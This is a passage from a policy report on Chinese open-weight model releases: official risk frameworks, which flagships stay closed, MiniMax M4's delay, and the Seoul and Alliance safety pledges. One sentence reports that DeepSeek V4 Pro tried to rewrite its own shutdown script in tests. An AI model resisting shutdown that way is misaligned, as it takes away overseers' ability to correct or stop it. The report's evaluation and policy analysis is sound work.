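| Xi, July 2026 | "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |

Xi did not say which aim should take priority when they conflict, or whether "open source" covers the weights of the most powerful models. "Control" is vague too. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists, Rebecca Arcesati points out that Chinese officials have used the word to mean political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. But Xi also called for measures against "loss of control", a phrase that Arcesati had not known him to apply specifically to AI before. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu notes that Chinese leaders used to leave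 safety to the end of their speeches or mention it in passing.

Xi also announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been founded in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, according to Geopolitechs, a site that analyses Chinese technology policy. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries, but no Western countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with access to models in place of development loans. Xi's own pledges to developing countries were more modest: 5,000 training places over five years, a set of regional cooperation centres, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of these pledges commits China to keep publishing weights.

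### What official guidance names as risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is the fullest official account of what could go wrong with open models. A technical standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre issued it in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet and AI regulator. Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the Chinese government's first authoritative discussion of open-weight risks and expect parts of it to become binding standards.

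The framework lists two risks specific to open models. A defect in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and open models make it easier for criminals to train what the framework calls "malicious models". It proposes assessing more carefully how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find that unsatisfying, and it does not address criminals who fine-tune models for malicious use.

The framework also warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. That advice suits open models, because a model that lacks this knowledge when it is released will still lack it after download unless someone adds it. For loss of control, the framework recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. Developers can use these measures on their own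 servers but not on copies that other people have downloaded.

The framework also introduces five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, the level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The factors don't include whether the weights are public, which is odd because a developer can't know how widely people use a model they run privately, or for what.

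### Political content and misuse

Sheehan and Singer say that control over politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far. Open models raise this concern because a dissident can run a downloaded copy without any official watching. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, still thinks the concern is unlikely to end open releases. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, whatever model they use. The most capable models also need expensive hardware. Developers train some political restrictions into the weights as well, but this protection is weak because fine-tuning can change it.

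Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger. A Chinese model that helped criminals attack hospitals or banks could hurt China directly and damage its reputation abroad, and Webster recalls the blame China received over Covid. But he argues that China is already vulnerable to American spies, who have better models, and that less capable attackers need skill and computing power as well as a model. A senior engineer at Z.ai similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people could run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China.

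Both arguments look weaker now that GLM-5.3 has produced working Firefox attacks at a cost within reach of an ordinary criminal group.

One worry is that a model could give an attacker the knowledge they lack to make biological or chemical weapons. Huang Li, a scholar whose work has state research funding, wants the government to bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone synthesise such weapons or find software vulnerabilities. Webster expects that a convincing demonstration of such harm, in a lab or in an attack, could push leaders towards new controls. Leaders might still settle for filtered training data and better refusals instead of a ban on publishing.

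### Committed for now, or undecided

Quartz (2026) presented Xi's speech as a bid to make China the leading advocate for open-source AI. Alex He is more cautious in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, written for a Canadian think tank. He expects China to stay committed to openness "for now" because, while the country is still catching up, openness helps it spread its models and gain support in the developing world. But he notes that Xi never explicitly committed China to open models. If Chinese companies take the lead, he expects them to have more reason to protect their weights than to share them.

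Webster reads the speech as evidence that the government has not made up its mind. "Open source and openness" was already a stock phrase in a 2017 state plan, so Xi was not announcing a new policy by repeating it, and he gave security equal weight. Officials have let each release through because they judged its risks acceptable, and they could judge the next one differently. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American labs would probably run into any new danger first, so he suggests that officials may believe they have time to block later releases if they need to.

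Waiting for a warning works only if officials then act on it. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was such a warning, and Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 about six months later.

Alex He and Webster agree about China's current approach but differ about what would change it. Alex He thinks China would restrict its models once they became too valuable to give away, while Webster thinks it would do so once they became too dangerous. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 could serve either purpose, depending on the rules. To protect valuable technology, the government would restrict its best models whether or not they were dangerous, but to prevent misuse it would have to test each model for dangerous abilities and hold back only those that have them.

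## Which models stay closed or are published late

None of the nine companies publishes everything it trains. Most release a flagship's weights on launch day or within about two weeks. But on 7 December 2026, two of the newest flagships, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and MiniMax's M4, were available only through their makers' own services. MiniMax says M4's weights must wait for safety tests. Alibaba does not appear to have given a reason.

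### What each company publishes

The table shows the latest flagship on record for each company, which may not be the newest model for DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Baidu. The fourth column gives the time between a model's launch on the developer's API and the publication of its weights.

| Developer | Flagship | Other open models | API launch to weights | Reason given for closure or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
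| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (closed) | Qwen4-35B-A3B, Qwen3.8-Max | 10 days for Qwen3.8-Max | None found |
| MiniMax | M4 (weights promised) | M3.1 Flash | Still waiting after 4 days | Safety tests |
| ByteDance | Doubao (closed) | A coding model and a screen-control tool | No weights | None found |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Kimi K3 | About 12 days; 11 for K3 | None found |
| Tencent | Hy4 (open) | Earlier models | About 16 days | None found |
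| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (open) | V4.1 Flash | Same day | No delay |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 (unclear) | GLM-5.3 | Unclear | None found |
| Xiaomi | MiMo V2.5 Pro (open) | Unclear | Unclear | None found |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 (open) | Smaller Ernie 4.5 models | Unclear | None found |

Z.ai's row is the least certain. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports benchmark results that include GLM-5.4, but it is unclear whether the model's weights are public.

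Alibaba and MiniMax publish the weights of smaller models but keep their largest ones closed. MiniMax released the weights of M3.1 Flash, which has 428 billion parameters, on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). Its closed model, M4, has 2.74 trillion parameters. A developer loses few sales by releasing a small model, since many of the people who download it would never have paid for the flagship.

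### Alibaba's Max models

Alibaba had opened more than 460 Qwen models by mid-August 2026, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. But it had kept its flagship Max models closed, and customers could reach them only through an API, according to Yicai's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. Alibaba also kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed but let anyone download the less capable Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* calls this a shift from open to closed models and notes that Alibaba had also begun charging for Qwen Code, its coding tool.

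Alibaba's staff seem to have disagreed about whether to release model weights in full. According to Cheung and Wang, the Chinese news outlet The Paper reported in January 2026 that the technical team wanted full release, while management put more emphasis on income from the API. Cheung and Wang add that the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. This is a second-hand summary of one press account, but it fits what Alibaba did that spring. In this account, neither side was arguing about danger.

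Alibaba then changed course. It previewed Qwen3.8 in July without benchmarks or weights (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*). On 3 August it launched Qwen3.8-Max on its API and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). The weights came out on 13 August. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 two weeks earlier, so competition probably influenced the decision.

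Competition can't be the whole explanation, though. Moonshot had also published K3.1 Pro by the time Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, but this time Alibaba did not release the weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that smaller versions would follow soon. Alibaba had released one of them, Qwen4-35B-A3B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence by 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

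The most likely reason is revenue. Alibaba charged foreign customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, and charges a quarter less for Qwen4-Max, at $1.50 and $4.50. Only Alibaba can sell Qwen4-Max, so every customer the lower price attracts has to pay Alibaba. If the model were open, some of those customers would go to other hosts.

Safety is a weaker explanation, although Alibaba did take precautions. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company removed training data meant to improve attack skills and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The effects of data filtering persist after the weights are downloaded, so filtering makes publication safer and is not a reason to withhold them.

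Regulators may have had some influence. Cheung and Wang cite a July Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. In October the government proposed its export controls. But Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max after the ministry's meetings. Tencent published Hy4 four days after Qwen4-Max launched, so if officials did tell Alibaba to withhold weights, they did not tell every developer.

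### ByteDance and Baidu

ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, which Cheung and Wang cite as evidence that China's technology elite disagrees about open weights. There is no sign that safety is the reason. Doubao is already popular, so ByteDance has less need than a startup to win attention by giving a model away. Releasing the weights would also let rivals put the model into their own apps, as Tencent did with DeepSeek's.

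Baidu switched from closed to open models with Ernie 4.5, five months after DeepSeek released R1. Z.ai also had a closed flagship in 2024, and one of its directors told ChinaTalk that the company changed its mind after R1. The timing suggests that R1 also influenced Baidu. Releasing Ernie 4.5 openly does not commit Baidu to publishing its later flagships.

### The delays of spring 2026

In early April 2026 several companies seemed to pause the release of model weights at the same time. *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed six unpublished models from four developers: MiniMax-M2.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro and three versions of Z.ai's GLM-5. The companies reportedly all said that the model needed more work and that the weights would come later. By this account, none of them mentioned danger or revenue.

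The article suggests that regulators had asked the labs to wait, that officials had informally coordinated a pause, or that each lab had decided that giving away its flagship models was no longer worthwhile. It offers no evidence for any of these explanations and quotes none of the statements it describes. Most companies would say "It needs more work" about a late product, so similar wording is weak evidence of coordination.

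Later releases are evidence against a general instruction to stop releasing open weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, the successor to the Xiaomi model on the list, all came out with open weights that same month. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was open by June. It is harder to establish when, or whether, MiniMax-M2.7 and the listed GLM models became downloadable.

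Alibaba, by contrast, published two smaller Qwen3.6 models but kept the stronger Plus and Max-Preview versions closed. It thus only partly kept a promise to open "Qwen3.6", and developers waiting for the best version did not get it. Revenue seems a more likely reason than unfinished work, since Alibaba was already selling the stronger versions.

### Whether the wait works as a safety check

Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, K3.1 Pro and Hy4 all went on sale through an API between ten and sixteen days before their weights appeared. During that time, the developer can read its logs to see what people try to do with the model, and outside researchers can test it for dangerous abilities. If someone finds one, the developer can still retrain the model or withhold the weights.

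For the trial to work, testers need the model as downloaders will have it, without the filters an API usually adds. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them.

The developer must also be willing to change its plans. On the day it opened the API for Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba promised to release the weights, before outsiders had tested the finished model. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3 a day ahead of schedule. Either company could still have cancelled, but neither seems to have made publication depend on what users or testers found.

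Outside test results have tended to come out too late to influence the release of a model's weights. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, but the weights were already public. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro, which according to 智东西 came out on 25 November, 104 days after the weights. DeepSeek may have run its own tests before release, and Concordia may have shared early results privately, but the published assessment could not have helped anyone outside the company argue for a delay.

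A simpler explanation for the wait is commercial. Interest in a new model peaks at launch, and the developer is the only seller for those two weeks. Lv reported that DeepSeek launched the official V4 Pro and published its weights on the same day, so the wait isn't technically necessary.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December under which it assesses a model's weights separately from its web and API service. DeepSeek also tests any model it plans to open without service-level guardrails, which an API trial alone cannot do. An internal ethics committee must approve the weights of DeepSeek's more capable models. The policy is too new to have a record of stopping releases.

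### MiniMax M4

MiniMax is the clearest case of a Chinese developer holding back weights because of danger. On 20 November it published research in which MIM, an internal model, had found practical attacks on several encryption schemes, including candidates from competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that MIM also solved 55 previously unsolved problems in a public code-breaking challenge. MiniMax stressed that MIM had broken only research and competition schemes, not widely used standards such as AES or RSA.

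The company released the attack code but not the model, MIM, which has no public weights or API. Qualified researchers can request access by email. This is a reasonable policy because the code exposes weaknesses in particular schemes that few people rely on, while anyone with MIM could search for weaknesses in others.

M4 followed on 3 December. MiniMax advertised it as being at the frontier of "Chinese and open-source models", although its weights were not available. The company had weakened the model's cyberattack abilities in the public version and reserved a stronger cyber edition for approved research institutions. It said it would publish the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks, according to *MiniMax M4*, a summary of the launch by the software directory TrustList.

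A more specific reason for the delay emerged on 7 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report, says that MiniMax was delaying the weights over concerns about encryption, and that its head of AI safety said an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST. This sounds like the MIM research, so MIM may be a version of M4, but the reports don't make this clear.

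There are grounds to suspect a commercial motive, since MiniMax is M4's only seller while the weights stay private and does not appear to have said what test result would stop the release. But a company that cared only about sales would have little reason to weaken the version it was selling. Export rules also seem an unlikely cause. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that state media had said in October that MiniMax was cleared to take its models abroad, though that clearance came before M4's launch and may not cover it.

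M4 scores 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, level with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public, so withholding M4 does little to keep general ability out of reach. The value of the delay depends on how much hacking and code-breaking skill M4 has beyond K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had responded to similar worries about K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking data before publishing the model.

The evaluators' hardest job will be to find out whether the weakening lasts once people have the weights. Filters on MiniMax's servers would not apply to copies run elsewhere. If the company weakened M4 through training instead, testers would need the weights to fine-tune it on attack examples and see how easily the lost skills return.

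## What Chinese developers have pledged about releasing weights

Besides MiniMax's promise to test M4 before publishing it and DeepSeek's company-wide December policy, Chinese developers have made promises as a group. The broadest, from December 2024, commits companies to testing models before release and taking "appropriate safety measures" for open-source work, but it doesn't specify when they would keep a model's weights private. A stricter pledge, made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier, does include a condition for withholding weights. Few Chinese companies signed it, and those that did appear not to have carried it out.

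### Who signed what

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks and to follow it. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. According to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. More companies joined later, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) counts three Chinese signatories by early 2025.

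On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The Alliance is an industry consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, drafted the text. The signatories include seven of the nine developers this report follows: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Beijing Volcano Engine), MiniMax (listed as Shanghai Xiyu) and DeepSeek (listed as "Beijing DeepQuest").

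Moonshot and Xiaomi are not among the first 17 signatories. There were 22 by January 2026, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. CAICT doesn't name the newer signatories, so either company may have signed since.

Nobody can enforce the Alliance pledge, but it has more official weight than a private promise. Singer points out that Alliance working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A pledge made through the Alliance could therefore become a binding rule.

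On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners launched CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), an expanded version of the Alliance text. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, state-backed labs and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to Britain's AISI. Two days later, also at the conference, CAICT and others issued an initiative on the safety of open-source models.

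### The Alliance's clause on open source

In the only clause of the Alliance text that concerns publishing weights, companies promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The clause is part of the first commitment, in which they also promise to appoint someone responsible for safety, set up risk-assessment teams and define "realistic safety risk baselines".

An "initiative" could be a released model or a wider community project. CnAISDA's version includes the same English clause and a clearer Chinese text. Translated literally, the Chinese commits companies to take "corresponding" safety measures "when open-sourcing", so the promise applies to the act of release. "Corresponding" presumably means in proportion to the risk, but the text doesn't define levels of risk.

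Almost any precaution would satisfy this clause, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data, refusal training that a downloader can remove with a little fine-tuning, and arguably a warning on the download page.

In the second, firmer commitment, companies promise to have specialists "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update", using red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. For large models, though, they promise to prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A hospital or bank would want to know about these abilities before buying a model. The priorities don't include cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the companies don't say what they would do if a model failed.

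CnAISDA's version changes little of this. Its sixth commitment adds a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". This promise is relevant to published weights, whose main danger is misuse, but the document does not connect it to the open-source clause. The new version drops a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and adds a seventh commitment on international cooperation.

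Singer suggests that China left out red lines because it was counting on AI for economic growth. After its crackdown on technology companies during the Covid years, the government did not want to appear to overregulate. The signatories had their own reason to leave them out, since most of the leading developers among them publish their strongest models and a red line could have stopped some of those releases.

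### What Zhipu promised in Seoul

The Seoul signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give examples. They agreed to say what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't bring the risk below it.

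When the UK government announced the pledge, it emphasized that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted this condition. CAICT's 2026 report describes the Seoul pledge more mildly, as a promise to complete specified tests before release, and doesn't mention the withholding condition.

Each company sets its own thresholds, so the pledge is only as strict as the company makes it. The companies agree to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the thresholds. A developer could set its threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. The main protection against this is the requirement to publish the reasoning behind a threshold, so that outsiders could criticise one that was too lenient.

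The withholding condition should be harder to meet for open weights than for a closed model, because the server-side safeguards that help limit a closed model's risk don't count once the weights are public. The companies also promise to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", which includes someone fine-tuning away a model's refusals. A developer that took the pledge seriously would therefore have to test the model with its refusals removed. If that version was too dangerous, the developer could sell access to the model but not publish the weights.

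However, the Seoul pledge applies only to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Z.ai could argue that its models don't qualify, because GLM-5.3 was well behind the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis' index in October 2026.

This definition depends on how a model compares with its rivals, regardless of how dangerous it is. Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of hacking skill in April and an open model reaches the same level in October. In April the closed developer would have to apply its threshold. By October the best closed models would probably be more capable, so the open developer could say that its model was not at the frontier, even though anyone could now download a model with that dangerous skill.

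### Whether publishing weights counts as deployment

The withholding condition in the Seoul text depends on the word "deploy", which the text doesn't define. On a narrow reading, a company deploys a model only when it runs the model as a service. Publishing the weights wouldn't count as deployment, and the people who download them would be the ones deploying the model. The wording gives this reading some support. Elsewhere the companies promise security controls for "unreleased model weights", so the drafters could have used "release" in the withholding condition but chose not to.

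The pledge makes more sense if publishing weights counts as deployment. The 16 original signatories included Meta and Mistral AI, both known for publishing weights, and the narrower reading would have exempted much of their most important work. It would also, absurdly, bar Z.ai from offering a dangerous model through its own API, where it can monitor and ban users, but let it post the same model on Hugging Face. Still, a company that wanted to publish could point out that the pledge does not define deployment.

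Under the Alliance text, it makes no practical difference whether publishing weights counts as deployment, because the signatories never promised to refrain from deploying anything. They did promise testing before "release", which plainly covers publishing weights. They use "deployment" mostly for running AI systems on hardware and software, so publishing weights probably doesn't count. CnAISDA's version uses the same words.

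The July 2025 open-source initiative is about running an open ecosystem safely, and none of its four principles concerns whether a particular model should be released openly. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reports that CAICT issued it with the UN Industrial Development Organization, the British Standards Institution, Ant Group and other partners. The principles, which the issuers call on the global AI community to adopt, are safety standards, secure open-source infrastructure, responsible use and inclusive international collaboration. Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, is the only AI developer that City News Service names among the issuers.

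### Five questions for each text

The table compares the texts on the points that would matter if a developer discovered that its model was dangerous shortly before release. The row for the companies' disclosures is based on CAICT's summary of them.

| Text | Names a capability threshold? | Requires a test before release? | States a withholding condition? | Names who decides? | Provides for outside checking? |
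|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes, but each company sets its own | Yes, before deployment | Yes, if the company can't keep risks below its threshold | No, each company assigns roles itself | Partly, "as appropriate" |
| Alliance commitments, December 2024 | No, only "risk baselines" | Yes | No | A safety lead, with no stated power to stop a release | Only general oversight by "all stakeholders" |
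| Company disclosures, July 2025 | Some risk baselines | Red-teaming methods described | None listed | Safety teams described | Not yet |
| CnAISDA version, July 2025 | No, only "risk baselines" | Yes | No | A safety lead, as above | Only general oversight, as above |
| Open-source initiative, July 2025 | Not in its four principles | Not in its four principles | Not in its four principles | Not in its four principles | Not in its four principles |

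Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, signed both the Seoul and the Alliance pledges. If its testers had found before release that the model could produce the Firefox attacks Epoch AI later reported, the Alliance pledge would have required Z.ai to take some appropriate measure and tell the public about the risk, perhaps in the model's documentation. Z.ai could have added refusal training and a paragraph of warning, then published the weights the next day.

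Under the Seoul pledge, whether Z.ai should have released GLM-5.3's weights would depend on the company's threshold for hacking ability. If Z.ai had set that threshold at cheap, automated attacks on a widely used browser, and the model could still carry them out after its refusals were removed, the company should have kept the weights private. If it had set no threshold, nobody outside the company could tell whether GLM-5.3 had crossed one.

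None of the collective texts adequately specifies who decides whether to release a model. The Alliance companies promise to "designate" a safety leader, but that person might be able to block a launch or might only write the report on it. DeepSeek's own December policy, which includes an ethics committee, is more specific about this than anything the companies have signed together.

The Seoul text is also vague about outside checks, though less so than the Alliance text. Signatories affirm that they will use both internal and external red-teaming, and they agree to consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate". They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models, which a company could do by explaining that outsiders take no part.

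### What the companies disclosed in 2025

After the Alliance signing, CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including how their safety teams were structured and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as reference points. Concordia AI took the follow-up as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation.

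In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, which CAICT put on a public website. They averaged about 2.4 practices each, for a pledge with six commitments. CAICT's 2026 report says the disclosures covered safety teams, risk-management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. It mentions no practice specific to publishing weights. Some companies may have described one on the website, but if so, CAICT left it out of its summary.

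In the same report, CAICT warns that openness makes misuse easier and that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models. It adds that a company building on someone else's open model can't see its training data and can only add filters afterwards. In one of the report's examples, Ollama, a popular program for running models privately, left a network port open by default with no password, so strangers could reach a privately run copy of DeepSeek's model.

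CAICT recommends safety practices for three stages: developing a model, deploying it, and running applications built on it. A developer that publishes a model's weights controls only the first stage, so the advice on the other two applies to whoever runs a copy of the model.

CAICT gives examples of companies that set their own risk limits. It says Alibaba checks for compliance on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property throughout a product's life. For frontier risks, its example is OpenAI, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels and, in CAICT's account, permits deployment only at medium risk or below. This suggests that no signatory had disclosed similar levels by then, since a signatory would have been the obvious example, though CAICT may have overlooked a Chinese company that had.

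As of January 2026, nobody appears to have checked the disclosures. CAICT writes that the industry could in future use sandbox tests and work with third parties to verify what companies disclose. CAICT would be a natural choice to do the checking because it already tests models, but it works closely with the companies. Its report thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for guidance and support.

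Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT has historically published its benchmark results without naming the models. A company choosing between Qwen and GLM therefore could not have used these results to find out which was safer. In February 2026 CAICT expanded the benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories.

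### Whether DeepSeek declined a second pledge

DeepSeek signed the Alliance text in December 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes CnAISDA's July 2025 version as a "second round of commitments" from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". If that is right, the absence is important because DeepSeek did the most to popularise Chinese open models.

The opposing account is that there was no second round. On this view, no company had yet signed the July document because it was the Alliance's plan for follow-up work, and DeepSeek had just joined other large companies in disclosing how it carried out the first pledge.

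Neither account fits the published document very well. It has seven commitments in the same form as the Alliance's six, and its preamble calls them a "code of conduct", so it isn't a work plan. It also has no list of company signatories from which DeepSeek could be missing. The members of CnAISDA launched it, and the founding members that Concordia AI lists are all universities, research institutes, state-backed labs and think tanks.

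CAICT's launch announcement better fits the "work plan" description. CAICT said it would work with the "signatory companies" to put the new version into practice through disclosure and testing. It seems to have assumed that the companies that signed the first pledge would also be signatories to the second. In January 2026 it still reported 22 signatories for the Alliance text and gave no separate figure for CnAISDA's.

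There is no good evidence that DeepSeek refused anything. Other companies may have endorsed the new version at the conference while DeepSeek did not, which would explain what AI Frontiers reported. Even then, DeepSeek would have turned down only the new promises on misuse and international cooperation, because the clause on open-source releases is the same in both versions and DeepSeek had already signed it.

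### Whether Zhipu kept the Seoul pledge

The Seoul signatories committed to publishing their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers called global compliance "patchy" and said that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, supports that judgement. It covers twelve published frameworks, none of them from a Chinese company. Ten belong to original Seoul signatories. The other six original signatories, Zhipu, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, are missing. Zhipu's failure was therefore common and not limited to Chinese companies. METR may have left out documents that it did not consider full frameworks.

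Publishing weights doesn't excuse the lack of a framework, since Meta had published the weights of its Llama models and still produced one. But a developer that publishes its best models has more trouble writing a framework. METR identifies measures to keep unauthorised people from getting a model's weights as a common element of these policies, and such measures make little sense for a model that anyone may download. That leaves the decision whether to publish at all, which a commercial developer of open models would least like to constrain.

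Z.ai may have published a framework since. In *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's list of its briefings for September 2026 mentions a "staged model release" for GLM-5.3, so the company took at least some care over the release. Staging a release gives a developer time to notice problems, but the Seoul pledge requires a rule published beforehand that outsiders can hold the company to.

### Red lines outside the pledges

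In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that sets risk thresholds, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models against it. According to the laboratory's report on those tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the framework uses "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warning. The tests cover seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, strategic deception and self-replication.

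For each danger, the laboratory considers the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. Open weights affect the first two most. A cautious evaluator would have to assume the worst plausible environment for any model whose weights will be released.

This framework would fill the biggest gap in the Alliance text, but it was written by a research laboratory and a safety organisation, and the companies that signed the Alliance pledge have not collectively promised to use it. CnAISDA's version contains no red lines, although the laboratory, which had some to offer, was among the institutions that launched it the same month.

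### Promises made in 2026

The main collective pledge of 2026 was a set of safety commitments for AI agents. According to Concordia AI, 13 Chinese companies signed it in early February under the Alliance's leadership. Because the pledge is about agents, it doesn't settle whether companies should release the weights of the underlying models.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open models or track how they spread, according to Concordia AI's summary of their paper. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that this could change quickly if the models' abilities jump. They propose a national risk assessment centre that would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators. It would sort models into three tiers by how capable they are and how widely they can spread, with the top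 tier for models that could pose a serious threat in the hands of malicious users.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares developers and governments in several jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. It recommends basing the openness of each release on a rigorous risk assessment. According to Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, the researcher Stephen Casper told a Washington seminar that developers had "a pretty rich toolkit" for making closed models safe. For open models, he said, the main bottlenecks included risk management and governance as well as unsolved technical problems.

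The more specific promises of 2026 have come from individual companies. Besides MiniMax and DeepSeek, Moonshot made a public statement in October about Kimi's hacking abilities.

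## What Moonshot tested and removed before publishing Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed hacking material from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. The company reported that this lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test from 90.5% to 81.0%. Kimi K3, published three months earlier, had done little to stop people from using it for hacking, although British and American government testers found it much less skilled than the best US models.

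### Which safeguards survive publication

Server-side safeguards don't come with a model's published weights. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, where a filter was active, and on another company's servers, which ran the official weights without a filter. Agarwal also turned off K3's step-by-step reasoning in the unfiltered set-up, so the audit can't isolate the effect of the filter.

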